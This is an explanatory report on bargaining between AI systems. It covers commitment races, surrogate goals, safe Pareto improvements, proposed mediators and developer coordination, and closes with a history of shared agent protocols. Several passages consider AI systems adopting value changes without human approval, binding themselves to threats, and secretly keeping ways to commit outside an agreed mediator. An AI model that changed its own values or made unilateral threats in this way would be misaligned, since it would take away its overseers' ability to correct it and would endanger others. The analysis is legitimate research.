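The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* describes a brief report on its first work in this area. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) sets out a workflow for these tests and a rough account of which behaviour counts as clearly bad. It focuses on clear mistakes because training a model to bargain differently in general could have harmful side effects. DiGiovanni expects that such mistakes may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he doesn't know how well results from current models will apply to future ones.

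## Why the timing matters and what could close off the option

A rash commitment does the most damage if nobody can undo it once the consequences are clear. DiGiovanni's 2026 model of AI bargaining describes what agents can still change at each stage of a dispute, and suggests that most chances to prevent a conflict come before bargaining starts.

### Before and after the agents know each other's programs

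The model divides a dispute between Alice and Bob at time T, when each agent first knows which single program the other has committed to. In the bargaining phase, which follows T, the agents report their demands and what they will do if talks fail, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. They either agree on a split or lock in incompatible demands and carry out their stated fallbacks.

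In the first section's 60% example, T is 1:30, when both systems have verified each other's demands. By then the clash is certain, because neither program has an alternative to its demand. Renegotiation programs could still soften the conflict after 1:30, but only if both systems had chosen them earlier.

In the pre-bargaining phase, before T, an agent can make a partial commitment, which limits which programs it may later use but doesn't pick one. For example, it might hand its remaining decisions to a successor that has a surrogate goal or follows a particular decision theory. It might also write strong norms of impartiality into a model spec, a document that describes how an AI system should behave, and let others audit it. The agent can then delay choosing its demand until it has learned more or developed better ways to commit.

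An agent can also open or close an information channel that would tell it whether the other has committed, such as a server both sides trust. In the first section, Alice closed hers so that Bob couldn't influence her by committing early. She might do this if she wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will follow it, while Bob can already bind himself to a crude, high demand. She would keep the channel closed until her program was ready.

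The example suggests why developers might want to act early. An AI system may be able to lock in a flat demand long before it can prove that it will follow a conditional program, so in the meantime its most credible commitments would be its crudest. If developers had already agreed on a mediator, each system would start that period partly committed to sending its demands there, and would have less reason to stop watching the other.

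This argument goes beyond the model, which doesn't represent developers' choices. The model also covers only two agents at a time, so it leaves out reputation. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information, but DiGiovanni doesn't expect relaxing either assumption to change which remedies look most promising.

### Losing the ability or the incentive to cooperate

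Lock-out happens when an early choice makes a cooperative form of bargaining impossible or unattractive later. DiGiovanni applies the idea to safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) in an agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). In implementation lock-out, AI systems can no longer use an SPI. In incentive lock-out, they all could, but at least one would rather not.

In his example of implementation lock-out, some developers who haven't thought much about surrogate goals forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval, as a sensible precaution against drift towards unintended goals. Later, a war between AI systems wipes out humanity. The system could still protect what it values from further threats by adopting a surrogate goal, but nobody is left to approve the change.

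DiGiovanni suggests an exception for cases where the change is a surrogate goal and the system cannot possibly check with humans. He thinks this would add minimal risk of misalignment. The risk depends on how well the system applies the exception, since it would have to judge for itself whether the change qualifies and whether it can still reach any humans.

The mediator proposal could create the same problem. A system that may make threats and conditional commitments only through a mediator cannot make them if a war destroys the mediator. If the rule covered every commitment, including changes to the system's own values, it would also prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal. Developers would need an exception here too, and a broad one would give systems an excuse to commit on their own.

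Incentive lock-out may be harder to notice because no rule forbids anything. For instance, the main theorem on renegotiation programs assumes that agents commit simultaneously. It may be harder to give agents a reason to renegotiate once one of them has committed. In that case, a developer could lose the option by waiting until its rival has committed.

### Why a surrogate goal may have to come first

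An agent that expects to have a surrogate goal may demand more, just as one that expects a fallback may, so the order of its commitments matters. Suppose a company will soon negotiate with a rival over a market, and plans to give its AI system a surrogate goal meant to make the rival threaten to burn money instead of harming the company. If the company fixes its demand before installing the goal, it may ask for a larger share because it knows that any threat the rival carries out will probably do it no harm.

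If the company installs the surrogate goal first and then lets the system choose what to demand, the system has no reason to demand more than the company would have without a surrogate goal, because it dislikes burned money as much as the company dislikes real damage. This order may matter to the rival, which may threaten the company's real interests if it expects the surrogate goal to lead to higher demands.

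This is the reasoning behind Oesterheld's "decision factorization", which DiGiovanni treats as a hypothesis. The hypothesis becomes more likely if counterparts insist on foreknowledge independence, the condition discussed earlier that an agent sets its demand without regard to the protection it expects from an SPI. On the strictest reading, even an agreement to use a mediator would have to wait until the surrogate goal was in place. An agreement that fixed only a procedure would probably do less harm than one that fixed someone's demand.

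### What CLR asks of developers

The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) reported in its annual review that it had started drafting policies to propose to AI companies and planned to turn them into practical requests in 2026. DiGiovanni's agenda, published that April, describes a "pitch" for the technical staff who make training and deployment decisions. The pitch would explain SPIs and point to historical precedents such as single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies. It would also show how current practices could cause lock-out and suggest low-effort ways to avoid it.

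One low-effort measure is to include good material about SPIs in training data. Another is a checklist of warning signs that people and AI systems could consult before making a decision. DiGiovanni would drop the checklist if most of the danger came from something it couldn't fix, such as the general pressure of a commitment race. The side effects he worries about could even include lock-out. For instance, a model trained to postpone all commitments might postpone adopting a surrogate goal that had to come first.

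CLR is asking for much less than a mediator would require. A developer could make an exception to its rule on value changes and add some documents to its training data without speaking to a rival. To install a mediator, rivals would have to choose a common rule, pay for the infrastructure and restrict what their own systems may do.

The smaller request also achieves less. It keeps SPIs available but doesn't stop a system from locking in a demand by itself, and a conflict might break out before anyone has put an SPI in place. DiGiovanni recognises this second danger but gives it less emphasis, because asking developers to keep an option open is less controversial than asking them to prioritise SPIs. In December 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk's research list included plans for a 2027 agenda on SPIs but apparently no finished pitch.

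### Whether capable systems would solve the problem themselves

If SPIs benefit everyone, AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe might start using them without help. DiGiovanni thinks they probably will, but he isn't certain enough to rely on it when the stakes are so high. Ordinary progress in AI may not produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining, and an earlier system or a person may already have closed off the option.

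His earlier post, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, gives a more general reason for doubt. Better technology helps with what he calls collective action problems, where agents want the same outcome and lack only the means to reach it. In bargaining problems, agents want different outcomes and stand in each other's way. Greater capability doesn't obviously solve these, because it also gives each agent better ways to press its own demand.

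Capable agents might still avoid clashes if they could predict one another, but DiGiovanni doubts that they could do so from past behaviour alone. Alice could study Bob's record, but he made those decisions using beliefs about other agents that he has since revised. The stakes may also have been lower and the rule of law stronger, so Alice would have to guess how far the record applies to an unprecedented dispute. She might do better by asking what she would do in Bob's place. However, DiGiovanni thinks rational agents may form several clusters, and that similarity helps an agent predict only the members of its own cluster.

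Later systems may also inherit poor ways of making decisions. DiGiovanni's agenda cites work suggesting that becoming more capable doesn't by itself correct an agent's attitudes towards decision theory. An agent's willingness to use SPIs could therefore depend on views that its human developers or earlier AI systems happened to hold, even if nobody deliberately locked those views in.

### Whether commitment races are real

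Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI safety, rejects the premise, replying to Kokotajlo that races happen only between agents who respond foolishly when someone appears to be committed. His example is a game in which two players divide $10 and both get nothing if they can't agree. Yudkowsky considers $5 fair. If the other player demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than $5 on average, however early the other player commits to it, so they would have done better to ask for $5.

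The same policy leads to larger losses if disagreement is worse than getting nothing. In the first section's Chicken table, a crash gives each driver −9, and 3 each is the natural fair outcome. To make a commitment to Dare worth less than 3 to Bob, Alice has to Dare back with a probability slightly above 1/7. If Bob has committed anyway, her expected payoff is about −0.4, while Swerving would have given her 1.

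Alice accepts that loss because her policy should deter Bob from committing. But the policy can deter him only if he knows about it or expects it, and DiGiovanni's argument about the trusted server suggests that Bob may prefer to commit without finding out. Bob may also have a different idea of what is fair, in which case each would treat the other as a bully, as Kokotajlo's two systems do.

Kokotajlo accepted that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle such cases well, but he wasn't yet confident that people would build such agents. Developers might design a system to consider only the consequences of each action. Or a system might pick up this way of thinking early on and get caught in a race before it could improve itself. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about mature systems than about the immature ones that may come first, which a mediator would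 have to restrain.

The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that these races create no time pressure. It considers artificial superintelligences (ASIs) in distant parts of the universe that learn about each other's commitments only by running simulations. Such an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it simulates anyone else and before its thinking has used so much computing power that others can no longer simulate it.

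Two agents that commit blindly may still ask for too much, so the post proposes a graduated punishment. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then half a point more for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If x is the share each agent finally keeps, then

x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x),

so x is 47. The overlap has cost each agent 3 points compared with an even split. The extra half-point matters because otherwise an agent could demand 70% at no risk to itself, hoping to meet someone who had asked for only 30%.

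The losses grow quickly with the overlap. If each agent demands D%, the same rule leaves each with (200 − 3D)%. Two demands for 60% would leave each agent with 20%, and two demands for two-thirds would leave both with nothing. According to the post, superintelligent agents should be able to guess each other's demands well enough to avoid large overlaps, but DiGiovanni doubts that they can.

The post's author later lost confidence in the argument. On April 13, 2025, he or she put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine its counterpart accurately enough to be influenced by it. Three days later, the author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw. An agent may benefit from making an exception for any counterpart that bound itself to an ultimatum before knowing about the exception. Giving in to such a counterpart avoids a fight and doesn't encourage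 anyone else to copy it. But if agents make this exception, they again have a reason to bind themselves early and in ignorance, and the race may return. The author still thought the graduated punishment could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

Even without the flaw, the argument would apply less well to rivals on the same planet. An agent that learns only through simulations can choose when to look, but a state or company may find out about a rival's commitment even if it doesn't want to. DiGiovanni's model leaves open whether agents can force others to verify their commitments.

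### Deals that are possible only while the outcome is uncertain

A separate argument for moving early doesn't depend on commitment races. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) argues that some deals work only while neither side knows who will come out ahead. A homeowner, for instance, can't insure a house against a lightning strike that has already happened.

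Its main example is an agreement between the United States and China to share future resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a lead so large that the other cannot resist. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both powers care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. A power that wins with probability p therefore values the contest as much as a guaranteed 10,000ᵖ units. The table shows this amount for different values of p.

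| Stronger power's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker power would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 |

When both powers are equally likely to win, an equal split gives each 5,000 units, 50 times the least it would accept. A power refuses an equal split once its chance of winning passes about 92%. Some deal remains possible unless one power is certain to win, but the weaker power's best possible share shrinks as its chance of winning falls.

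The result depends heavily on how the powers value resources. A power that cared equally about every additional unit would value an even contest at just over 5,000 units and turn down the equal split. An AI system whose goals worked this way might see no point in an early deal, though its developers might see one.

A deal must also hold after the uncertainty is gone, when one side may be strong enough to break it. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow at the same pace, so that no single breach would be decisive, or jointly build an impartial military force controlled by AI. Each might also hand authority to AI systems that would punish a breach even when punishment no longer served any purpose. These would be the kind of unilateral commitments that worry CLR, and a dispute over what counted as a breach could bring the two sides' systems into conflict. Forethought acknowledges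 that each side may struggle to verify what the other's system would do, and that the first such mechanisms would be largely untested.

### The danger of fixing a bad rule

Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough to make them well. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought still favours allowing some early deals, with safeguards. One is a cap on what anyone can commit, perhaps 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. Another is a clause that lets an agreed future AI model cancel a deal if it was clearly unwise given what people could have known at the time.

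The designers of an early mediator could make similar mistakes. The algorithm in which Finnveden found a flaw came with a formal proof, but it still rewarded counterparts for bargaining more aggressively. If developers had built it into a mediator and trained their systems to use nothing else, they might have had to renegotiate the rule after the systems had learned to exploit it.

An expiry date would guarantee a chance to correct mistakes in the agreement. Forethought notes that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. But whichever side is stronger when an agreement expires can insist on better terms, and both sides may race to be the stronger one. Developers could reduce the need for corrections by agreeing on very little at first. For example, a rule that only keeps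 demands sealed until both have arrived leaves fewer mistakes to correct than one that also chooses the fallback.

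## Whether rival developers would agree on a mediator

Even a rule that only keeps both sides' demands sealed until both have arrived is useless unless rival developers adopt it together. In 2021, Torges examined for the Center on Long-Term Risk whether developers would coordinate to prevent disastrous bargaining between their systems, and concluded that they might, but that nobody should count on it.

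### Why systems trained apart may bargain badly together

Torges expects the most trouble between systems that different developers have trained separately. A system that fails to reach deals in training usually earns less reward, so it learns to get along with the kind of counterpart it trains with, but it may meet a very different kind after release. He compares this with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Average offers from Western university students usually fall between 42% and 48%. In research by Henrich and colleagues that Torges cites, average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Someone who grew up with one norm may reject an offer that seems generous under another.

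Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied the problem with small agents that learned by trial and error. In their simplest game, two players each choose a concert, and both get nothing if they choose differently:

| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

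Bach gives the players the larger total payoff, and Stravinsky gives them the more equal split. A coin toss between the two concerts gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which is the best result under the Nash bargaining solution. An impartial person could defend any of these three options. But if one developer trains its agent to maximise the total and another trains its agent to favour equality, the agents go to different concerts.

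In a harder game, two agents moved around a grid collecting coins. Some coins took both agents to collect and benefited one more than the other, while either agent could collect the rest alone. Each agent also punished its counterpart for apparent cheating. The table shows how well pairs of agents did, where 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the two rules and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate.

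| First agent's rule | Second agent: larger total | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Larger total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents following different rules did very badly in one arrangement (0.12), but the difference did no harm in the other (0.92). This may be because each agent in the second arrangement followed the rule that favoured its counterpart, so neither saw anything to punish. Elsewhere, agents sometimes mistook an honest attempt to follow another fair rule for cheating, and retaliated.

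Agents that accepted either rule avoided most of the damage. But when a flexible agent met one that insisted on less inequality, the flexible agent followed the other's rule. Each developer would therefore like the other's agent to be the flexible one.

These agents couldn't talk to each other. More recent evidence, from language models that could, is less worrying. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of models exchanged messages and then bought from a shared pool of resources. If they tried to buy more than the pool contained, both got nothing. In the most competitive version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini earned 79.8% of the best possible joint reward, compared with 68.2% for two copies of GPT-5 mini and 63.7% for two copies of Sonnet. Mixed pairs did not always do better when the models' interests were more compatible, but the results show that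 models from different companies can bargain well together.

Current models may also be too agreeable to reveal a clash of norms. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* found that language models in its 2025 bargaining game negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), the larger of two open-weight OpenAI models mostly avoided claiming things that its counterpart also wanted. Torges points out that a system that accepts every offer is easy to exploit, so developers probably wouldn't settle for such a system. Incompatible ideas of fairness could start to matter once developers train their systems to insist on more.

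### What developers don't know may help them

Like DiGiovanni, Torges doubts that we can rely on later, more capable systems to solve the problem themselves. Any common rule they choose will favour one of them, so they would have to bargain over which rule to use, and could fail at that too.

Developers may find it easier to agree on a mediator because they can't easily predict what their future systems will want or which rule will suit those systems best. They can still see that a catastrophic conflict would be bad for everyone.

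In an example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, two companies must choose whether their negotiating agents will use ordinary language or structured messages. One company has a powerful language model and prefers ordinary language. The other has a more limited model, pays more to process text, and prefers structured messages. If they choose different formats, their agents misunderstand each other.

| | Player 2: Language | Player 2: Structured |
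|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Language** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1: Structured** | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

Suppose the companies must choose before either knows which position it will be in, and each thinks both positions are equally likely. Either shared format is then worth 4 to each company, and a mismatch is worth −2. Neither company now prefers one format over the other, so they only need to pick the same one.

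Torges adds that people tend to fear losses more than they value equal gains, which should make developers more eager to avoid a disaster than to win a slightly better deal. He also quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who argued that negotiators spend more effort looking for deals that help both sides when they don't know the limits of what they could get. They may miss some gains, but they are less likely to get stuck in a standoff.

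This ignorance may not last. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for AI companies to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, but also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. If a leading company proposed a mediator, its rivals would have similar reasons to ask whether the mediator's rules favoured whoever was ahead.

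Torges proposes tournaments in which systems from different developers interact during training or before release, so that developers can find and fix incompatibilities. These tournaments could make it harder to agree on a bargaining rule, because they would also show each developer which rule suits its system. Developers may therefore do better to agree on the rule first and then use the tournaments to check that their systems follow it.

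### Compatible systems or one joint system

Developers who wanted to prevent conflict could make their separate systems compatible or build a single system together. Torges suggests that developers taking the first approach could share, for example, a measure of welfare, a fixed procedure for high-stakes negotiations, and instructions for the people who rate an AI system's bargaining during training. Using a mediator would also fit the first approach, because each developer would keep its own system.

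If every developer took part in a joint system, there would be no separate AI systems to bargain with each other. A joint system would also be harder to back out of. Torges tentatively prefers it, especially in a close race, but the developers would still have to agree on what the system should value and how to share its benefits. Combining their resources might also speed up AI development.

He thinks developers may nevertheless choose compatible systems because of transaction costs, meaning the costs of making and keeping an agreement. He divides them into three kinds:

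- **Search costs** are small either way, because there are few leading developers and they know each other.
- **Bargaining costs** are hard to compare. Technical standards are complicated to negotiate, but so is a new institution.
- **Governance and enforcement costs** favour compatible systems. Two companies building a joint system would have to combine teams and management, whereas Torges expects an agreement on compatible features to need little enforcement.

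The difference grows with the number of developers, since adding another company to a standard is usually easy. Torges knew of no case in which organisations had merged or built a single system purely to solve a coordination problem. They usually agree on standards or conventions instead, and AI companies have started to do the same for their agents.

His estimate fits a shared message format better than a mediator with exclusive control over commitments. With such a mediator, someone would have to check that no participating system could commit by other means, and this checking could be the most expensive part of the arrangement.

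### A bargaining module that spreads because it works

Developers might make their systems compatible without trying to prevent conflict. Torges imagines two labs whose early systems interact badly. Each lab adjusts its system until the two systems work well together, and the improvement carries over to later versions. This would take several rounds of releases, and the early failures would have to be mild enough to learn from. Systems might also be compatible because the labs train them in similar ways, although the same training procedure can produce incompatible rules if it starts from different random values.

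Another route is the third-party bargaining module from the first section, though Torges mentions it only briefly and doesn't consider it guaranteed. The company selling the module wouldn't need to persuade anyone that AI conflict is a serious danger. If two agents with the module reached better deals than two agents without it, each sale would make it more useful to the next customer. The commitment register relies on the same network effect.

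But customers would probably judge the module by everyday negotiations over things like prices and delivery dates, and would have little chance to see how it handled a rare, catastrophic threat. A rival module that got slightly better prices by making riskier demands might outsell it. A developer could also install a safe module for routine business and let its system make its most important commitments outside it.

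Regulators could encourage compatibility by requiring developers to test new systems against existing ones in a closed environment. Later developers would then adapt to whichever system came first. Torges warns that this might encourage developers to race to be first so that everyone else has to adapt to their preferred way of bargaining.

### When an agreement enforces itself

In the format example, the companies do badly without an agreement. Madmon and Tennenholtz calculate an equilibrium in which each company picks its preferred format with probability 7/12. The companies' agents then use different formats slightly more than half the time. Each company's average payoff is 11/12, for a total of 11/6, compared with 8 if they shared either format.

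Once both players use ordinary language, neither wants to switch alone, because Player 1's payoff would fall from 5 to −2 and Player 2's from 3 to −2. Torges calls such agreements largely self-enforcing for this reason. Nobody has to watch for cheating because a company that left would hurt itself.

A company might still hold out for a better agreement. If Player 2 insisted on structured messages for one round, it would lose 5 compared with accepting language. If Player 1 then gave in, Player 2 would gain 2 in every later round and be ahead after three of those rounds. Torges also acknowledges that a company may abandon a sensible agreement because it has new leaders or because the drawbacks come sooner than the benefits.

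An agreement to make commitments only through a mediator is different, because a developer can gain by leaving it. Suppose two developers' systems are playing the first section's game of Chicken, and the mediator gets both to Swerve, so each gets 3. If one system can still bind itself to Dare and prove it before the other acts, the other does best to Swerve, and the first gets more than 3.

| Agreement | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving while the other stays |
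|---|---|---|
| Use ordinary language | 5 for Player 1, 3 for Player 2 | −2 for either |
| Commit only through the mediator | 3 for either | 5 for either |

If both developers secretly keep the ability to commit outside the mediator, they are back in the original game and may both get −9. The agreement is still valuable to them, but each would like to be the only one to break it.

A penalty could remove the temptation, but it would have to exceed 2 if the other developers always caught and punished violations, or 4 if they did so half the time. Catching a violation should be fairly easy once it happens, since a commitment can't pressure anyone who doesn't know about it. But by then the violator may have become too powerful to punish. Developers would therefore also need to check in advance whether a system could commit by itself.

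Torges's claim therefore supports a narrower agreement than the full proposal needs. Developers have good reason to keep using a common format for demands, but they could still make threats outside it.

### Paying developers to cooperate

A mediator can sometimes use money to get companies to agree without spending any. In the format example, Madmon and Tennenholtz have it promise a bonus worth 8 to a company that chooses language when the other chooses structured messages. The payoffs become:

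| | Player 2: Language | Player 2: Structured |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Language** | 5, 3 | 6, −2 |
| **Player 1: Structured** | −2, 6 | 3, 5 |

Each company now does better with language whatever the other chooses. Both therefore choose it, and the mediator never has to pay.

The promise works only if the companies believe the mediator could pay. The bonus here is as large as the total value of the agreement, so the mediator would need substantial resources even if it never used them. Madmon and Tennenholtz think a commercial platform could provide the bonus by changing what it charges for computing or access to models. Open-source and decentralised systems often have nobody with the authority to set such charges. For leading AI developers, a large cloud provider or a government might have enough money, but some cloud providers are also AI developers. Perhaps no bonus would be large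 enough if the developers believed control over the future was at stake.

Whoever funds the scheme also decides which company benefits more. The opposite promise would make both companies choose structured messages, which Player 2 prefers. The mediator could instead toss a fair coin to pick a format and recommend it to both companies. Each company would then have an expected payoff of 4, and neither would gain by ignoring the recommendation.

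Other schemes do cost money. Madmon and Tennenholtz also used published results from bargaining between 13 language models, and treated the choice of model as a game between two customers. They calculated that recommending a pair of models, and giving the customers vouchers if both followed the advice, would raise the customers' total payoff by about 30%. The vouchers would cost about 10% of the original total. A platform might pay this if better deals brought it more business, but a mediator for rare, catastrophic threats would have no steady income to pay for vouchers.

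### A rule that leaves one side worse off

Madmon and Tennenholtz's contract example, mentioned in the first section, shows why a rule that helps overall may still meet resistance. Each party can use an expensive AI model or a cheap one, and Player 2 can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the negotiation more efficient but also gives Player 2 more bargaining power. Left to themselves, both parties choose cheap models and Player 2 uses the tool:

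| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool allowed | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Tool banned | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
| Tool banned, and Player 1 pays 0.30 | 4.32 | 4.15 | 8.47 |

Player 2 loses 0.05 from the ban, so it would object, and would refuse to join if joining were voluntary. The last row, which isn't in the original example, shows that Player 1 gains enough from the ban to compensate Player 2 and still be better off. Madmon and Tennenholtz recognise that parties who lose out would object, and suggest that designers could require that no change leave anyone worse off.

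A developer that expected its AI systems to be unusually good at making credible threats would be in Player 2's position. A mediator would take away that advantage, so the developer might demand compensation. The amount would be hard to decide because the developer would have a reason to exaggerate its loss. Others might also object to paying a company to give up the ability to threaten them, since this would reward developers for building that ability.

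A badly designed ban can hurt everyone. In the game based on real language models, Madmon and Tennenholtz found that limiting both customers to a selection of Google's Gemini models raised their total payoff by about 11%. But if the selection included one outdated model, the customers could also settle on an outcome with a lower total payoff than they would have had with no restriction.

### Competition law

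Even developers who wanted a mediator might worry that discussing it with each other would raise problems under competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how US competition law applies to safety work between leading AI companies. The main concerns are agreements that restrict output, fix prices or divide markets, and exchanges of commercially sensitive information. Felstead considers common safety standards a useful form of cooperation, but notes that fear of legal action may discourage companies from cooperating even if they would win in court. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

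The legal risk became concrete in September 2026, after Amodei's essay called for a slowdown and a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company wouldn't wait for an exemption (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI's policy chief then said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

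On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Developers who asked for permission to build a mediator might worry that plaintiffs would use that request against them in the same way.

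The US government showed little support for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, though he was giving his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

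Developers may not need an antitrust exemption, however. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance from regulators. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice says in advance whether it would likely challenge a plan. One thought a standard-setting organisation could address safety concerns under current law, but another warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that reduced competition.

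The legal risk would probably depend on what the mediator did. A common format for sealed demands doesn't limit what anyone can sell, so it would look much like an ordinary technical standard. A mediator that settled commercial disputes could be riskier. In the earlier example, one company threatened to run negative advertisements unless a rival left the local market. If the mediator settled the dispute by giving each company part of the market, it might have arranged a deal that competition law prohibits. It could also learn the lowest price that each of several competitors would accept.

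Developers could exclude disputes between competitors over prices and markets, but the mediator would then get less practice with routine cases. The proposal's central restriction could also cause trouble, because if rival developers agreed to sell only AI agents that can't make commitments by themselves, customers might complain that the developers had agreed to make their products worse. A bargaining module that each developer bought independently would reduce this risk because it wouldn't require an agreement between rivals.

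### State projects and developers who stay out

Governments could exempt their own AI projects from competition law, but they may be less willing to cooperate. Torges expects rival national projects to be far more reluctant than altruistic developers to build a joint system. A mediator would let each country keep its own system, but each would still want proof that the other's system couldn't make threats by other means. A government might have to open a military system to foreign inspection to provide that proof.

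Even a company that favours restraint may worry about those that don't take part. In his call for a slowdown, Amodei also warned that not building AI could leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Felstead lists six members of the industry's existing safety body, the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six are American. A mediator that began in the forum would leave out Chinese developers and Elon Musk's xAI.

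In Chicken, a system outside the mediator could still bind itself to Dare, leaving a member with a payoff of 1. Members might therefore want their restriction to apply only among themselves, much as renegotiation programs offer a fallback only to each other. But if members' systems could still commit against outsiders, they could also commit against each other.

The mediator could make commitments against outsiders on its members' behalf. Game theorists have studied mediators that choose their users' actions based on who else has joined. Such commitments would give members' systems less need to commit on their own and outsiders more reason to join. But members would have to trust the mediator with their threats, and a country outside the arrangement might see it as a hostile alliance and respond by forming its own.

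## Shared protocols for AI agents as a test of developer cooperation

Since late 2024, rival AI companies have adopted common protocols, or rules for exchanging messages, that let their agents use outside tools, hand work to each other and pay for things. The history of these protocols is evidence of how readily competitors accept a system that one of them designed, although the protocols don't deal with threats.

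### Connecting agents to tools and to each other

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives AI agents a standard way to reach tools, data and applications. Anthropic open-sourced it in November 2024, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says MCP will stay 'open, neutral, and community-driven'*. About a year later, SD Times listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that supported it. Developers had also created more than 10,000 MCP servers, which are programs that give agents access to a tool or data source. Anthropic's main competitors had therefore adopted its design while Anthropic still ran the project.

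Anthropic then gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body announced on December 9, 2025 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its top-tier members. In February 2026, the foundation added 97 more members, including the Chinese companies Huawei and Lenovo (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

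The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different companies find each other and delegate tasks. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Google announced A2A on April 9, 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation on June 23, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). Some developers worried that A2A overlapped with MCP. InfoQ (2025) quoted one commenter who thought the donation had removed the danger that Google would use A2A to absorb competing standards and then eliminate them.

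IBM merged its own protocol into A2A in August 2025, and A2A's first stable version came out in March 2026. On August 17, 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the foundation's announcement, reports more than 150 supporting organisations. Some of them compete directly, and the foundation argues that they would not stay together if any one of them controlled the protocol.

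That count comes from the protocol's promoters, and a company can support a protocol without using it much. Products that use it are better evidence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have built A2A into their cloud platforms. Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to other apps, and Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to integrate with such assistants. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, this cooperation includes Chinese companies.

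### A payment protocol with more competition

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on September 16, 2025, according to the AP2 project's website. Most payment systems are designed for a person to click "buy", so a merchant can't easily tell whether an agent has permission to spend its user's money. AP2 lets the agent prove that it has permission.

According to PPC Land, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for secure logins, on April 28, 2026, about seven months after the protocol's launch. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments group. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the group working on how users delegate actions to agents.

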